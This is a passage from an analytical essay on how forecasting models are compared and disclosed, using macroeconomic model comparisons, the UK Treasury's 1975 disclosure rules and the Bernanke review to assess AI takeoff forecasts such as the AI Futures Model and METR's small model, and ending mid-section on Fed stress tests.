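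Sliders also make it easy to set up combinations that the forecasters consider unlikely. In their simulations, the parameters for progress in coding and in research taste tend to rise and fall together. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a takeoff feedback at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations. A visitor who speeds up coding and leaves research taste alone will miss this connection. Daniel Kokotajlo is not sure the connection is right, because a later takeoff might be very fast if a lot of computing power has built up by then.

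Correlated parameters also complicate the formal analysis, because Sobol's indices no longer divide the variance cleanly between them. Anderson and colleagues recommend measures that still work in that case, like the one they used for DICE.

A slider doesn't show how plausible each setting is. Saltelli and colleagues quote an old warning that "judicious fiddling" can make a complex model produce almost any behaviour, with parameter values that often look plausible. Someone who wants a date of 2028 or 2045 can probably find settings that produce it, and a screenshot of the result would look as authoritative as the forecasters' own. Saltelli (2016) recommends involving outsiders earlier, when modellers decide which inputs to vary and over what ranges. An outsider involved at that stage of the *AI 2027* model could have asked why α had no range.

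## Comparing models on common assumptions

Sensitivity analysis usually tests one model at a time, so it can miss flaws that the model's settings do not control. A model with different equations might produce a different answer from the same inputs. In a model comparison, several teams run their models on the same inputs to find out whether their answers differ and why.

The organisers first agree on the inputs, such as population growth, and on the results that every team will report. Any remaining difference between two models' results must come from something the teams did not standardise. The organisers can then copy one parameter or equation at a time from one model into the other and see how much the difference shrinks.

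Much of the work of comparing models is putting them in common terms. Wieland, Cwik and colleagues (2012) demonstrate this in *A New Comparative Approach to Macroeconomic Modeling and Policy Analysis* with two small models of the American economy. Both models use quarterly interest rates, so the researchers add an equation to each that converts the rate to an annual one. They also replace each model's rule for how the central bank sets interest rates with a common rule, and leave the other equations unchanged. One model does not include government spending, so they leave its results blank in comparisons that involve spending.

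### Energy and climate models

The Energy Modeling Forum has organised model comparisons since 1976, including a recent one on carbon pricing under the Paris Agreement. Skea and colleagues explain that some comparisons address a policy question and others are diagnostic. In a diagnostic test, every model might get the same population and carbon price, so that differences in the results point to differences in the models' structure. Climate modellers also share five storylines about how easily societies could cut emissions and adapt to warming.

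The US government's first social cost of carbon came from a comparison of this kind. In 2010, officials ran FUND, DICE and PAGE with the same discount rate, the same distribution for climate sensitivity, and the same paths for population, output and emissions, taken from an Energy Modeling Forum study. Because the models shared these inputs, the fivefold gap between FUND's $6 a tonne and PAGE's $30 had to come from other parts of the models, not from the discount rate, the usual explanation. Officials averaged the three results. Ackerman and Munitz later traced much of FUND's low figure to how it modeled farming.

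The IPCC's scenario database allows a looser comparison. Teams submit runs from many studies, often with different inputs, so two scenarios may differ for reasons unrelated to the models' equations.

### The Warwick bureau

Britain had a centre for comparing economic models from 1983 to 1999. Shortly before it opened, the Bank of England commissioned the economist M. J. Artis to find out why forecasts of the British economy differed. The Bank's *Why do forecasts differ?* notes that published summaries gave readers little way to judge the reasons.

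The new centre, the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau at the University of Warwick, could examine the models themselves. According to the University of Warwick's *More about the ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau*, research groups funded by the same programme had to deposit their current models and data there as a condition of their contracts. The Bureau also held the Treasury's model, and the Bank of England occasionally deposited its own voluntarily.

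John Whitley, who worked at the Bureau until 1992, described its findings in the Bank of England's *Economic models and policy making* (1997). Many of the differences between models came from how people had set up the simulations. For example, when simulating a rise in public spending, one team might hold interest rates fixed while another lets them rise. Their results would differ even if they used identical models.

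Once the Bureau had standardised the simulations as far as possible, it could look for differences in the equations. Fisher, Tanna and colleagues (1989), in *Comparative Properties of Models of the UK Economy*, ran six policy simulations on five models and traced differences to exchange rates, imports, consumption and how prices adjust. Turner, Wallis and Whitley (1989), in *Differences in the Properties of Large-Scale Macroeconometric Models*, focused on the labour-market equations in four models. They tested the equations statistically and rewrote some of them, which resolved differences between the models' overall results.

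Some disagreements between models turned out to be about policy. In a later *Comparative Properties of Models of the UK Economy*, Church, Mitchell and colleagues (1995) gave five models the same rules for adjusting income tax and interest rates. The models still gave different results, and a critical parameter was how quickly the government corrected its finances and met its inflation target. Ministers can partly choose that speed, so better data alone could not show what speed to assume.

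The Bureau did less to restore trust in the models. Whitley thought it had made them more transparent but might also have confirmed policymakers' feeling that there were as many views as models. Its funding shrank over four phases of four years each and then stopped.

### Putting the models on one computer

Comparing models takes a lot of work when each team has to run its own. Wieland and colleagues count only seven large macroeconomic comparison projects between 1988 and 2012, each of which needed several teams. One of these was used to test the Taylor rule, a formula that sets interest rates according to inflation and how far output is from its potential.

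Their alternative, the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, lets one researcher run all the models on a common platform. It held 50 models in 2011 and now holds more than 160, according to *Macroeconomic Model Data Base (MMB)*, a page from IMFS, the Frankfurt institute that hosts it. Its latest version came out in December 2025.

In one experiment, Wieland and colleagues raised government spending by 1% of output in three models of the American economy. Output immediately rose by about 1% in two of them, including the Federal Reserve's, but by about 0.4% in the third, a difference of about $180 billion in a $30 trillion economy. The researchers traced the smaller effect to households that expect higher taxes and interest rates later and cut their own spending at once. Changing the interest-rate rule made little difference to the size of the effect. But the third model's developers had chosen its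 parameters instead of estimating them from data, and the researchers advise caution about its numbers.

### Why agreement can mislead

Statisticians cannot treat a set of models as many separate pieces of evidence, as they can with a random sample of voters, because modellers borrow each other's equations, use the same data and move between teams.

By the mid-1970s, a British minister could consult four large economic models, from the Treasury, the Bank of England and two research institutes. Whitley writes that all four used the same basic Keynesian framework, in which demand drives the economy and supply plays little or no part. None could explain why output fell and inflation rose in 1974–75.

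In *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models*, Taylor and Wieland (2009) found that three American models gave almost identical estimates of how an unexpected change in interest rates affects output. This surprised them because the models differed in structure, data and estimation method. But one of the three is an extended version of another, and Taylor built the third. Earlier comparisons that included other models, such as the Federal Reserve's, had found longer-lasting effects. The agreement also did not extend to policy, since some interest-rate rules that were best in one model performed badly in another. Taylor and Wieland therefore suggest choosing the rule that does best on average across all three.

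A small calculation shows how far shared errors can mislead. Suppose five takeoff models share an error that is typically three years, and each has an independent error of about one year. Their forecasts will mostly lie within a year or two of one another. If the one-year errors were the only ones, averaging the five forecasts would leave a typical error of about 0.4 years. The real figure is

√(3² + 1²/5) ≈ 3.0 years

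The spread between models reflects only the errors they don't share, so a forecaster who uses it as a margin of error will be far too confident.

Counting scenarios can be even more misleading. A dozen teams supplied the more than 400 scenarios for the IPCC's 2018 report. Suppose two of those teams had submitted 250 of 400 scenarios, all relying on a technology that no other team used. Then 63% of the scenarios would rely on it, although only 17% of the teams had used it. Neither percentage is the probability that the world will use the technology, because teams choose which scenarios to run, and a team whose model cannot meet a temperature target has no scenario to submit for that target.

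Comparing models can make them less independent. Turner and colleagues reported that systematic comparison and testing led to more similar results. They had tested equations against data, so some of that convergence was probably real progress. But if modellers adjust an unusual result only to match everyone else's, agreement between the models becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

### METR's simpler model in full

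METR's small takeoff model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, is a useful case because he built it by simplifying the AI Futures Model. It has three equations. The first is the automation curve, with effective compute written as computing power, C, times software efficiency, S:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / H)^v

As before, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and H is the effective compute at which it can do half. The next equation describes software progress:

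growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

R is research output, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. After software has become 100 times as efficient, keeping up the same growth rate takes 4 times as much research if β is 0.3 and 100 times as much if β is 1. Research output depends on human labour, L, and on computing power:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones. When AI does 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. Extra labour has diminishing returns, so if α is 0.2, research output rises only 2.5-fold.

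METR lists these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Software improvement in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/v, the difficulty of further automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of research inputs, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Returns to labour and computing power together, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
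| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The model draws a value from each range independently, and values near the peak of the distribution are the most likely. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in METR's summary and mid-2032 further down the same page. The page also gives two upper figures for the gain in software efficiency by 2035, ten-million-fold and hundred-million-fold. The first discrepancy hardly matters, but anyone comparing the model with another would need to know which figures are right.

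For its sensitivity analysis, METR fixed one parameter at a time and drew the others at random. β and 1/v had the largest effects. Setting β to 0.9 moved the median to 2034. Raising 1/v moved it to 2036 only when 1/v exceeded 3.6, and Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require high values of both. Labour's share had little effect because computing power and labour, which automation boosts, both grow quickly.

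METR gives no range for the path of computing power, although Kwa finds that growth in computing power raises research output more than growth in labour does. In the model, a shortfall in chip production would reduce computing power directly and also slow software progress, because research needs computing power for experiments.

### What the partial agreement shows

With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model gives a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding, about two years before METR's date for 99% of all AI research. Kwa left out three features that can make progress faster in the larger model: time horizons that grow faster than exponentially, full automation of coding, and separate gains in research taste. He also let computing power substitute more easily for labour, which tends to make progress faster.

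A date in the early 2030s therefore does not depend on the disputed time-horizon curve. This is useful because that curve alone can shift the larger model's date by two decades.

The agreement is much weaker evidence for the assumptions Kwa kept. He based his parameters on other AI forecasting models and on asking around, and his path for computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Model's. Both models also use similar S-shaped automation curves. An error in any of these could make both dates wrong in the same direction.

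Kwa goes further and says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. He bases this claim on trying variations of the AI Futures Model, so it mostly applies to one family of models. A commenter on METR's post called the model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040.

### Definitions come first

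Takeoff models are hard to compare, partly because they forecast different events. The table's figures for GATE and for an updated version of Davidson's model come from the AI Futures Project.

| Model | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's parameters | AI replaces a company's whole coding staff | Late 2030 |
| METR's small model | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
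| Davidson's model, updated inputs | Human-level AI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE | Human-level AI | 2034 |

Changing the definition can shift a forecast date more than changing the model, so the dates may be less close than they look. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

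Even "99% automation" can mean different things. In METR's model, it multiplies effective human labour by 100. The AI Futures Model lets coding tasks substitute for one another slightly. With the value METR reports for that model, and AI doing its share instantly, effective coding labour rises by a factor of

(1 − f)^(−1.5)

At 50% automation, the multiplier on labour is 2.8, compared with 2 in METR's model. At 99%, it is 1,000, compared with 100. Two forecasters using these different models could agree on the date of 99% automation and still disagree tenfold about its effect on labour.

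### A first comparison of takeoff models

A first exercise could include METR's model, the AI Futures Model and GATE. The organisers could define automation as the share of researchers' working hours at a leading AI company in January 2026 that went to tasks AI can now complete without help, to a standard the company accepts. The fixed date matters because people move to new tasks as AI takes over old ones. Coding and other research should have separate figures, since the AI Futures Model treats them separately.

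Every model would start with the same automated share and the same rate of software progress. The organisers would then run each model twice, once with METR's path for computing power and once with a path in which growth stops at the end of 2027. This is easy for the two models that take computing power as an input. In *GATE*, computing power depends on the planner's investment, so the organisers would have to override the planner's choices, much as Wieland and colleagues replace a model's interest-rate rule. A separate run without the override would show how much of *GATE*'s result comes from the planner's investment decisions.

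For each year to 2040, the teams would report the automated share, software efficiency, and how much faster AI research goes than it would without AI. They would give a median and an 80% range for each, and leave a blank where a model has no equivalent. GATE's economic growth figures have no counterpart in the other two models, so the main comparison could not include them.

The organisers would then look for the sources of the gaps. For example, they could put METR's automation curve into the AI Futures Model, then change that model's research equation to match METR's. They should repeat the swaps in the opposite order, because the effect of changing one equation may depend on the other.

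A group without a competing model should run the exercise, though METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project would have to help. A university could do it, or a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Funders could require teams to deposit runnable versions of their models, as Warwick's funders did. Foundations could also provide money. The Sloan Foundation supported a three-year expansion of the macroeconomic database with the Hoover Institution, according to IMFS's *New version of "Macroeconomic Model Data Base" offers more than 150 models* (2020).

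The Warwick bureau's staff list implies an average of three to four full-time researchers, plus a director. A first round with three takeoff models should need less, perhaps two researchers for six months and a few weeks from each modelling team. At $200,000 per person-year, including overheads, that would cost about $250,000. Repeating it each year would cost less once the translation was done. It would resemble the annual "UK standard" forecast that Correa-Jimenez and colleagues propose, in which every model uses the same data and time horizons. By early December 2026, no group appeared to have announced such a comparison of takeoff models, though one may be preparing it privately.

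## How treasuries and central banks publish models and forecasts

People can't compare models unless they can run them. Schedule 5 of the Industry Act 1975 required the British Treasury to keep a model of the economy on a computer. For a time, the law gave everyone the right to make forecasts with that model from their own assumptions, during office hours and for a reasonable fee.

The Treasury also had to publish its own forecasts at least twice a year, with a margin of error where possible. From time to time it had to analyse the errors that would have remained if its assumptions had been correct. For example, if a forecast assumed that oil would cost $12 a barrel and the price rose to $30, the Treasury would have to work out what it would have forecast with oil at $30 and compare that with what happened. This separates errors in the model from errors caused by the wrong oil price.

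### Running the Treasury's model

In October 1976 the Treasury announced that it had licensed several computer bureaux, firms that rented out time on their machines, to offer the model to the public. Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, reports that an MP asked whether parliamentarians would get special access. A Treasury minister said no, but added that parliamentarians and other non-commercial users would pay a reduced royalty. By January 1978, according to Hansard (1978), five bureaux and three university computer centres offered the model, and the technical manual cost £1.50.

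Users got the program, its documentation and historical data. They had to supply the "forward data", the assumptions about the future that the model needs to produce a forecast. The Act did not require the Treasury to release its own. A critic could therefore test how the model responded to a tax cut, but could not simply rerun the official forecast. Users of METR's notebook would be in the same position without its eight entries.

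### Sleeping dogs

The schedule was named after Jeremy Bray, a Labour MP, but it passed largely on Conservative votes against a Labour government. By the summer of 1979 the Conservatives were in power and had to publish the forecasts themselves. The Department of Industry was about to amend the 1975 Act and asked whether the Treasury wanted to change the schedule.

In *Industry Act Amendments*, a memo to the chancellor, Shepherd (1979) advised against abolishing the duty to publish forecasts. Abolition would be politically difficult because the party had voted for the duty, and Bray might use the debate to propose stricter rules. There was also little to gain, because the schedule was "very loose" about what the forecasts had to contain, and the Treasury could legally cut their content "more or less indefinitely". Fred Atkinson, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, had wondered whether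 this was a chance to spare ministers "some of the discomforts of publishing forecasts", but he agreed to "let sleeping dogs lie".

The chancellor raised the matter again that autumn. One suggestion was to have a sympathetic backbencher propose the repeal. In HM Treasury's *Industry Bill* (1979), an official replied that this was technically easy but could cause great embarrassment, and that a free vote would probably go against repeal. The government would have to publish some figures anyway, such as the inflation assumptions that its actuary used. The official also pointed out that the Treasury already had considerable freedom over what it published, since the chancellor was thinking of dropping the public borrowing forecast from that month's publication.

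The disclosure duty survived because removing it would have looked bad, but its wording let ministers leave out one of the most important numbers. A disclosure rule that doesn't list what people must disclose can easily stay in force while they withhold important information.

The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 replaced this system. It made the OBR responsible for the official forecasts and requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. The commitment to publish the model is now weaker. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the Office for Budget Responsibility and HM Treasury* (2025), which is not legally binding, the OBR undertakes to publish updated documentation "as time and resources allow". In practice, though, access is better than in 1978, because anyone can download the code without paying a bureau.

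### What five institutions publish

| Institution | Model | Forecast | Judgement behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Equations, data and code for FRB/US | Policymakers' individual projections each quarter; the staff forecast after about five years | Staff explain it in the same delayed documents |
| New York Fed | Code for its own model | The model's forecast, which the bank says is not its official one | Plays a small part, since the numbers come from the model |
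| Bank of England | A 2013 paper describing its main model, COMPASS | A three-year forecast each quarter | Quarterly report and minutes; transcripts of meetings after eight years |
| European Central Bank | Working papers on its main models | Staff projections four times a year | Described in words with the projections |
| OBR | Code and a list of variables | A five-year forecast twice a year | Described in words with the forecast |

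An institution can disclose much about its model and little about its forecast, or the reverse. The New York Fed publishes a model that outsiders can run and numbers they can check, but those numbers do not represent its officials' views. The Bank of England publishes more detail about its official forecast than any other central bank, as Bernanke told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). The Federal Reserve's policy statement, by contrast, describes the outlook entirely in words.

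### Why the model does not explain the forecast

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after the inflation of 2021–23. He attended a whole forecasting round, including the meetings of the nine-member Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes a process in which only part of the forecast comes from the model.

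Staff begin the forecast about six weeks before a policy meeting. They enter conditioning assumptions, which are paths for variables that the forecast takes as given, such as the interest rate that financial markets expect and the government's announced tax and spending policy. They run COMPASS and other models, adjust the results by hand, and discuss them with the committee, which makes further changes and approves the final numbers.

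COMPASS assumes that people always expect inflation to return to the 2% target in the long run, so inflation in the model does return to 2%. Suppose the model forecasts 2.0% inflation in two years' time, but the committee thinks 2.8% is more likely because workers have started to ask for bigger raises. The committee then adds 0.8 points to the forecast. An outsider with a perfect copy of COMPASS would get 2.0% and have no way to find out why the committee's forecast was higher.

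If the committee adds 0.8 points every quarter, its forecasts may be fairly accurate while the equation stays wrong. Bernanke warned of judgements that "paper over problems with the models". He thought such adjustments, together with the habit of making each forecast by slightly changing the last one, could make the Bank slower to recognise that the economy had changed.

The conditioning assumptions cause a different problem, because they can make the published forecast differ from what the committee expects to happen. The forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path markets expect, even when the committee thinks they will be lower.

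Bernanke found the software out of date and full of makeshift fixes, which made it hard for staff to run alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. An earlier outside review, the Bank of England's *Review of the Monetary Policy*, had called the forecasting tools sound in 2012. Bernanke attributes the problems to staff being too busy producing the current forecast to maintain the models. That seems plausible, and the pressure would be greater on a group of three or four AI forecasters.

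The damage done by the weak tools is harder to judge. The Bank's forecasts got worse after 2020, but so did those of six other central banks and of private forecasters in Britain. Bernanke attributed this mainly to global shocks, such as the war in Ukraine. He told MPs he could not say whether better tools would have led to better interest-rate decisions.

### Fan charts or scenarios

Since 1996 the Bank of England had shown the uncertainty in its forecasts with fan charts, in which coloured bands spread out around a central line. Bernanke wanted to abolish them because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations and that the public ignored them. He recommended publishing scenarios instead, such as what would happen to inflation if oil became much more expensive, because a single forecast doesn't show why the committee chose one interest rate over another.

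In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses from economists, several of whom had worked at the Bank. Aikman points out that staff drew the fan charts by combining past forecast errors with the committee's judgement, without using COMPASS. Publishing the model would therefore not have helped anyone reproduce the bands.

He also defends the charts because outsiders could check them. If the Bank makes 40 forecasts and gives each outcome a 90% chance of falling inside the bands, about four should fall outside. If 12 do, the bands are too narrow. Nobody can check a scenario about expensive oil this way if oil stays cheap. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, added that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart.

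These objections are right about scenarios on their own, but the Bank can publish both scenarios and probabilities. Scenarios show which assumptions the committee worries about, and probabilities let outsiders check how accurate its forecasts were. AI forecasters who publish only a scenario, or only a median date, give up one of these benefits.

Several respondents asked who owned the forecast. Coroneo (2025) notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that central banks use forecasts both to make decisions and to manage market expectations. Jack Meaning, an economist at Barclays, argued that one forecast cannot do both jobs well, and that the staff should own it. Jumana Saleheen of Vanguard wanted each committee member to publish their own forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates. Adrian Pagan, an Australian economist, warned that people come to treat a published path for interest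 rates as a promise.

The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations in principle. It promised to introduce new data systems, rebuild or replace COMPASS, and set up a process to ensure that studying errors led to better models. In May 2025 it published two scenarios beside its central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 its minutes have included a statement from each committee member explaining their vote. These statements show which judgements each member made, but they do not go as far as the personal forecasts that Saleheen asked for.

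One of the unnamed economists whom Aikman and Barwell consulted made a more basic criticism. This economist said that the committee had misjudged the economy, and that the jump in inflation was not caused by how the Bank presented its forecasts. In the economist's view, the committee would have made the same decisions with fan charts, scenarios or anything else. Publishing a judgement does not improve it unless somebody later checks whether it was right.

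### The 1975 rule with AI numbers

Two of Bernanke's recommendations come close to the rule in the Industry Act. He wanted staff to highlight errors that did not come from wrong conditioning assumptions, and to use scenarios to split past errors into parts due to assumptions, judgements and everything else.

In an invented example of how this would work for AI, a forecaster predicts that AI's time horizon will double 3 times over the next year and assumes that computing power will grow by a certain amount. A year later the horizon has doubled 3.5 times, but computing power has grown less than the forecaster assumed. Rerunning the old model with the actual computing power gives 2.4 doublings.

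outcome − forecast = (rerun − forecast) + (outcome − rerun)

3.5 − 3.0 = (2.4 − 3.0) + (3.5 − 2.4)

+0.5 = −0.6 + 1.1

The forecast was only half a doubling too low because two larger errors partly cancelled. If the horizon started at one hour, the forecaster predicted 8 hours and the result was about 11. The forecaster expected too much computing power, which raised the forecast by 0.6 doublings, while an error in the model lowered it by 1.1. With the right computing power, the forecast would have been 5.3 hours, less than half the real horizon. If the forecaster corrects only the assumption about computing power, next year's forecast could easily be worse.

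The calculation can also show whether a judgemental adjustment helped. Suppose the model alone had given 2.6 doublings and the forecaster had added 0.4 by hand.

| | Computing power | Added by hand | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Assumed | – | 2.6 |
| Published forecast | Assumed | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Rerun | Actual | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Rerun without the adjustment | Actual | – | 2.0 |
| Outcome | – | – | 3.5 |

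The equations' forecast was off by 1.5 doublings, and the forecaster's adjustment reduced the error by 0.4 doublings. The forecaster's judgment improved on the model here, which would be useful to know before the next forecast.

To do this, the forecaster has to keep the model, its inputs and the adjustment exactly as they were on the day of publication. The outcome also has to be measurable, which is getting harder for time horizons. Cotra (2026) gives a real example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, so more than half the doublings she had expected for the whole year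 had already happened.

She published the trend and her adjustment separately, so readers can see that the adjustment went in the right direction and was probably too small. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 0.1 to 3.7 doublings from five hours. That much uncertainty would obscure the invented model error of 1.1. A forecaster also couldn't rerun the trend with a corrected assumption about computing power, because a trend over time contains no such assumption.

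### The AI Futures Project's own adjustments

Each member of the AI Futures Project publishes both the model's result with their own parameters and an "all-things-considered" forecast. They are more open about their adjustments to the model's result than the Bank of England was when Bernanke reviewed it, because each adjustment can be attributed to one named person.

In his December 2025 adjustment, Lifland delayed his median. He also moved back, from 2062 to 2085, the date by which he was 90% sure that AI would have automated coding. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but made very early and very late dates more likely. He also mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates. Readers cannot weigh that information, but it is better that they know it exists.

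A forecaster can adjust different results from the same model in opposite directions. In January 2026, Lifland's date for automated coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his date for AI that matches top experts at almost everything was about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. Anyone checking his judgement in a few years should score the two adjustments separately.

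Brendan Halstead, who added his own forecasts in August 2026, wrote some of his adjustments as rules that anyone with the simulations can apply. For example, he required a quarter of his simulations to take at least six months to get from automated coding to top-expert AI, because real research might have bottlenecks that the model lacks. He also cut the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident, a judgment that readers can't reproduce.

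### How newspapers misread the change

When the AI Futures Model came out, several newspapers implied that the people behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their forecast by more than they had. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from the new one, and attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo.

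The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. A newspaper that later compares the original most likely year, 2027, with a new median of 2030 will report a delay of three years, although the median has moved by only one. The AI Futures Project's website used a third statistic, the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median, which can differ from both.

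The forecasters admitted that they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. Their website had also used Lifland's parameters by default, which it disclosed, and they switched the default to Kokotajlo's. All the code and parameters were public throughout, but a small labelled table would have prevented more confusion than the code did.

They then published one, going back to 2018. Some of the early entries are reconstructions from other statements. These are some of their median dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks:

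| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

A record like this can be tested before the outcome is known. If a forecaster already uses all the available evidence, the next revision should be about as likely to go one way as the other. Lifland's full list has five revisions in a row towards earlier dates between 2021 and April 2025. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a run of five towards earlier dates would happen about one time in 32. He may have been reacting too slowly to new evidence, much like the Bank, which made small changes from one forecast to the next. He later moved his forecast from 2031 to 2035, which broke the pattern.

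### The revisions of 2026

In April the AI Futures Project again moved its forecast dates for automated coding earlier. Lifland's median went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's also moved about 18 months earlier. They gave four reasons. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test, and new models had scored well on it. Both men now thought the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

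The last change is a judgement about the milestone, whose value nobody has measured, while the others mostly reflect data. The update does not break down Kokotajlo's 18-month shift by change. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, so by this rough calculation the last change accounts for perhaps a third of the shift.

By August the forecasters had added two more ways to predict the date of automated coding. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested an uplift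 of 4 and a doubling time of three and a half months, which would reduce that to about nine months, but he discounted the surveys because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The AI Futures Project cautioned in a footnote that the forecasters might have unknowingly chosen parameters that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of a simple version before setting his. The three methods also share a forecaster, so they are not fully independent.

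The August update also changed the assumptions behind the forecasts. Previously, some forecasters had allowed for governments slowing AI down and others had not. Now all the dates are conditional on companies developing AI as fast as they technically can. This is a conditioning assumption like the Bank's path for interest rates, and it makes the forecasts easier to interpret. But if a government does impose a pause, readers will learn little about the model from a missed date.

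### Accounting for the errors

The project's grading of *AI 2027* is the closest thing it has to an account of its forecast errors. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of software engineering by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was 58–66% as fast as predicted when they averaged categories of predictions, but 75% or 84% as fast when they averaged the predictions individually.

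The errors in *AI 2027* are easier to interpret alongside those of other forecasters. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an Epoch AI analysis written with the AI Futures Project and another group, covers a survey of forecasts for the same year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. Other forecasters were therefore partly surprised in the same way as *AI 2027*, which is similar to what Bernanke found when he compared the Bank with its peers.

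The grading compares predictions with outcomes but never reruns the model, so it doesn't apply the 1975 rule. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that computing power had grown mostly as predicted, which suggests that slower-than-predicted progress elsewhere reflects an error in the model. However, they were very unsure about the largest training runs, because companies reveal so little about them.

The November update made this gap more serious. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up they had inferred from METR's report. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for AI that makes human researchers obsolete, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But the model had given that speed-up a chance of less than 4%, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would remain, and all of them would still contain whatever fault had made the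 others wrong.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the forecasters reacted too strongly. He had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts, partly because the report covers only AI research. It has no evidence on whether AI that automates research would soon match experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of that happening before 2028.

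His other main objection is that Anthropic may have sped up because it had more computing power for experiments. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, which gives the figure of roughly 1.7. If AI accounted for half, the figure would be about 1.4, leaving a much smaller speedup for the model to explain.

The dispute is about whether an error came from the assumptions or from the model, which is what the Industry Act asked the Treasury to work out. The AI Futures Project could start by rerunning its December 2025 model with the computing power that companies have actually had since then. In August, Halstead noted that nobody had updated those inputs since December and that he now expected companies to spend more. To fully tell the two sources of error apart, the forecasters would also need to know how much of that computing power Anthropic used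 for experiments.

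## Openness when a model sets the rules

The Federal Reserve's stress-test models measure the banks themselves, and the results determine how much capital each bank must have. A bank that knows the equations can therefore rearrange its business to lower its requirement. A company that has a central bank's inflation model learns how officials think, but it can't use the model to reduce its own legal duties. AI companies will be in the same position as the banks wherever lawmakers tie their duties to a model or a threshold.

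### From a modelled loss to a requirement

Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, so it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Shareholders usually earn a higher return when the bank makes the same loans with less capital, which gives banks a reason to want low capital requirements.

Each year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates how much capital every large bank would lose in it. In the 2026 version, unemployment peaks at 10%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the 21 component models that produce the estimates. Some project losses on loans or trading, others project income, and the rest combine these projections into a capital ratio for each of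 nine quarters. The ratio is a bank's common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less.

The Fed then calculates a stress capital buffer for each bank. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Fed staff, give the formula:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year of planned dividends

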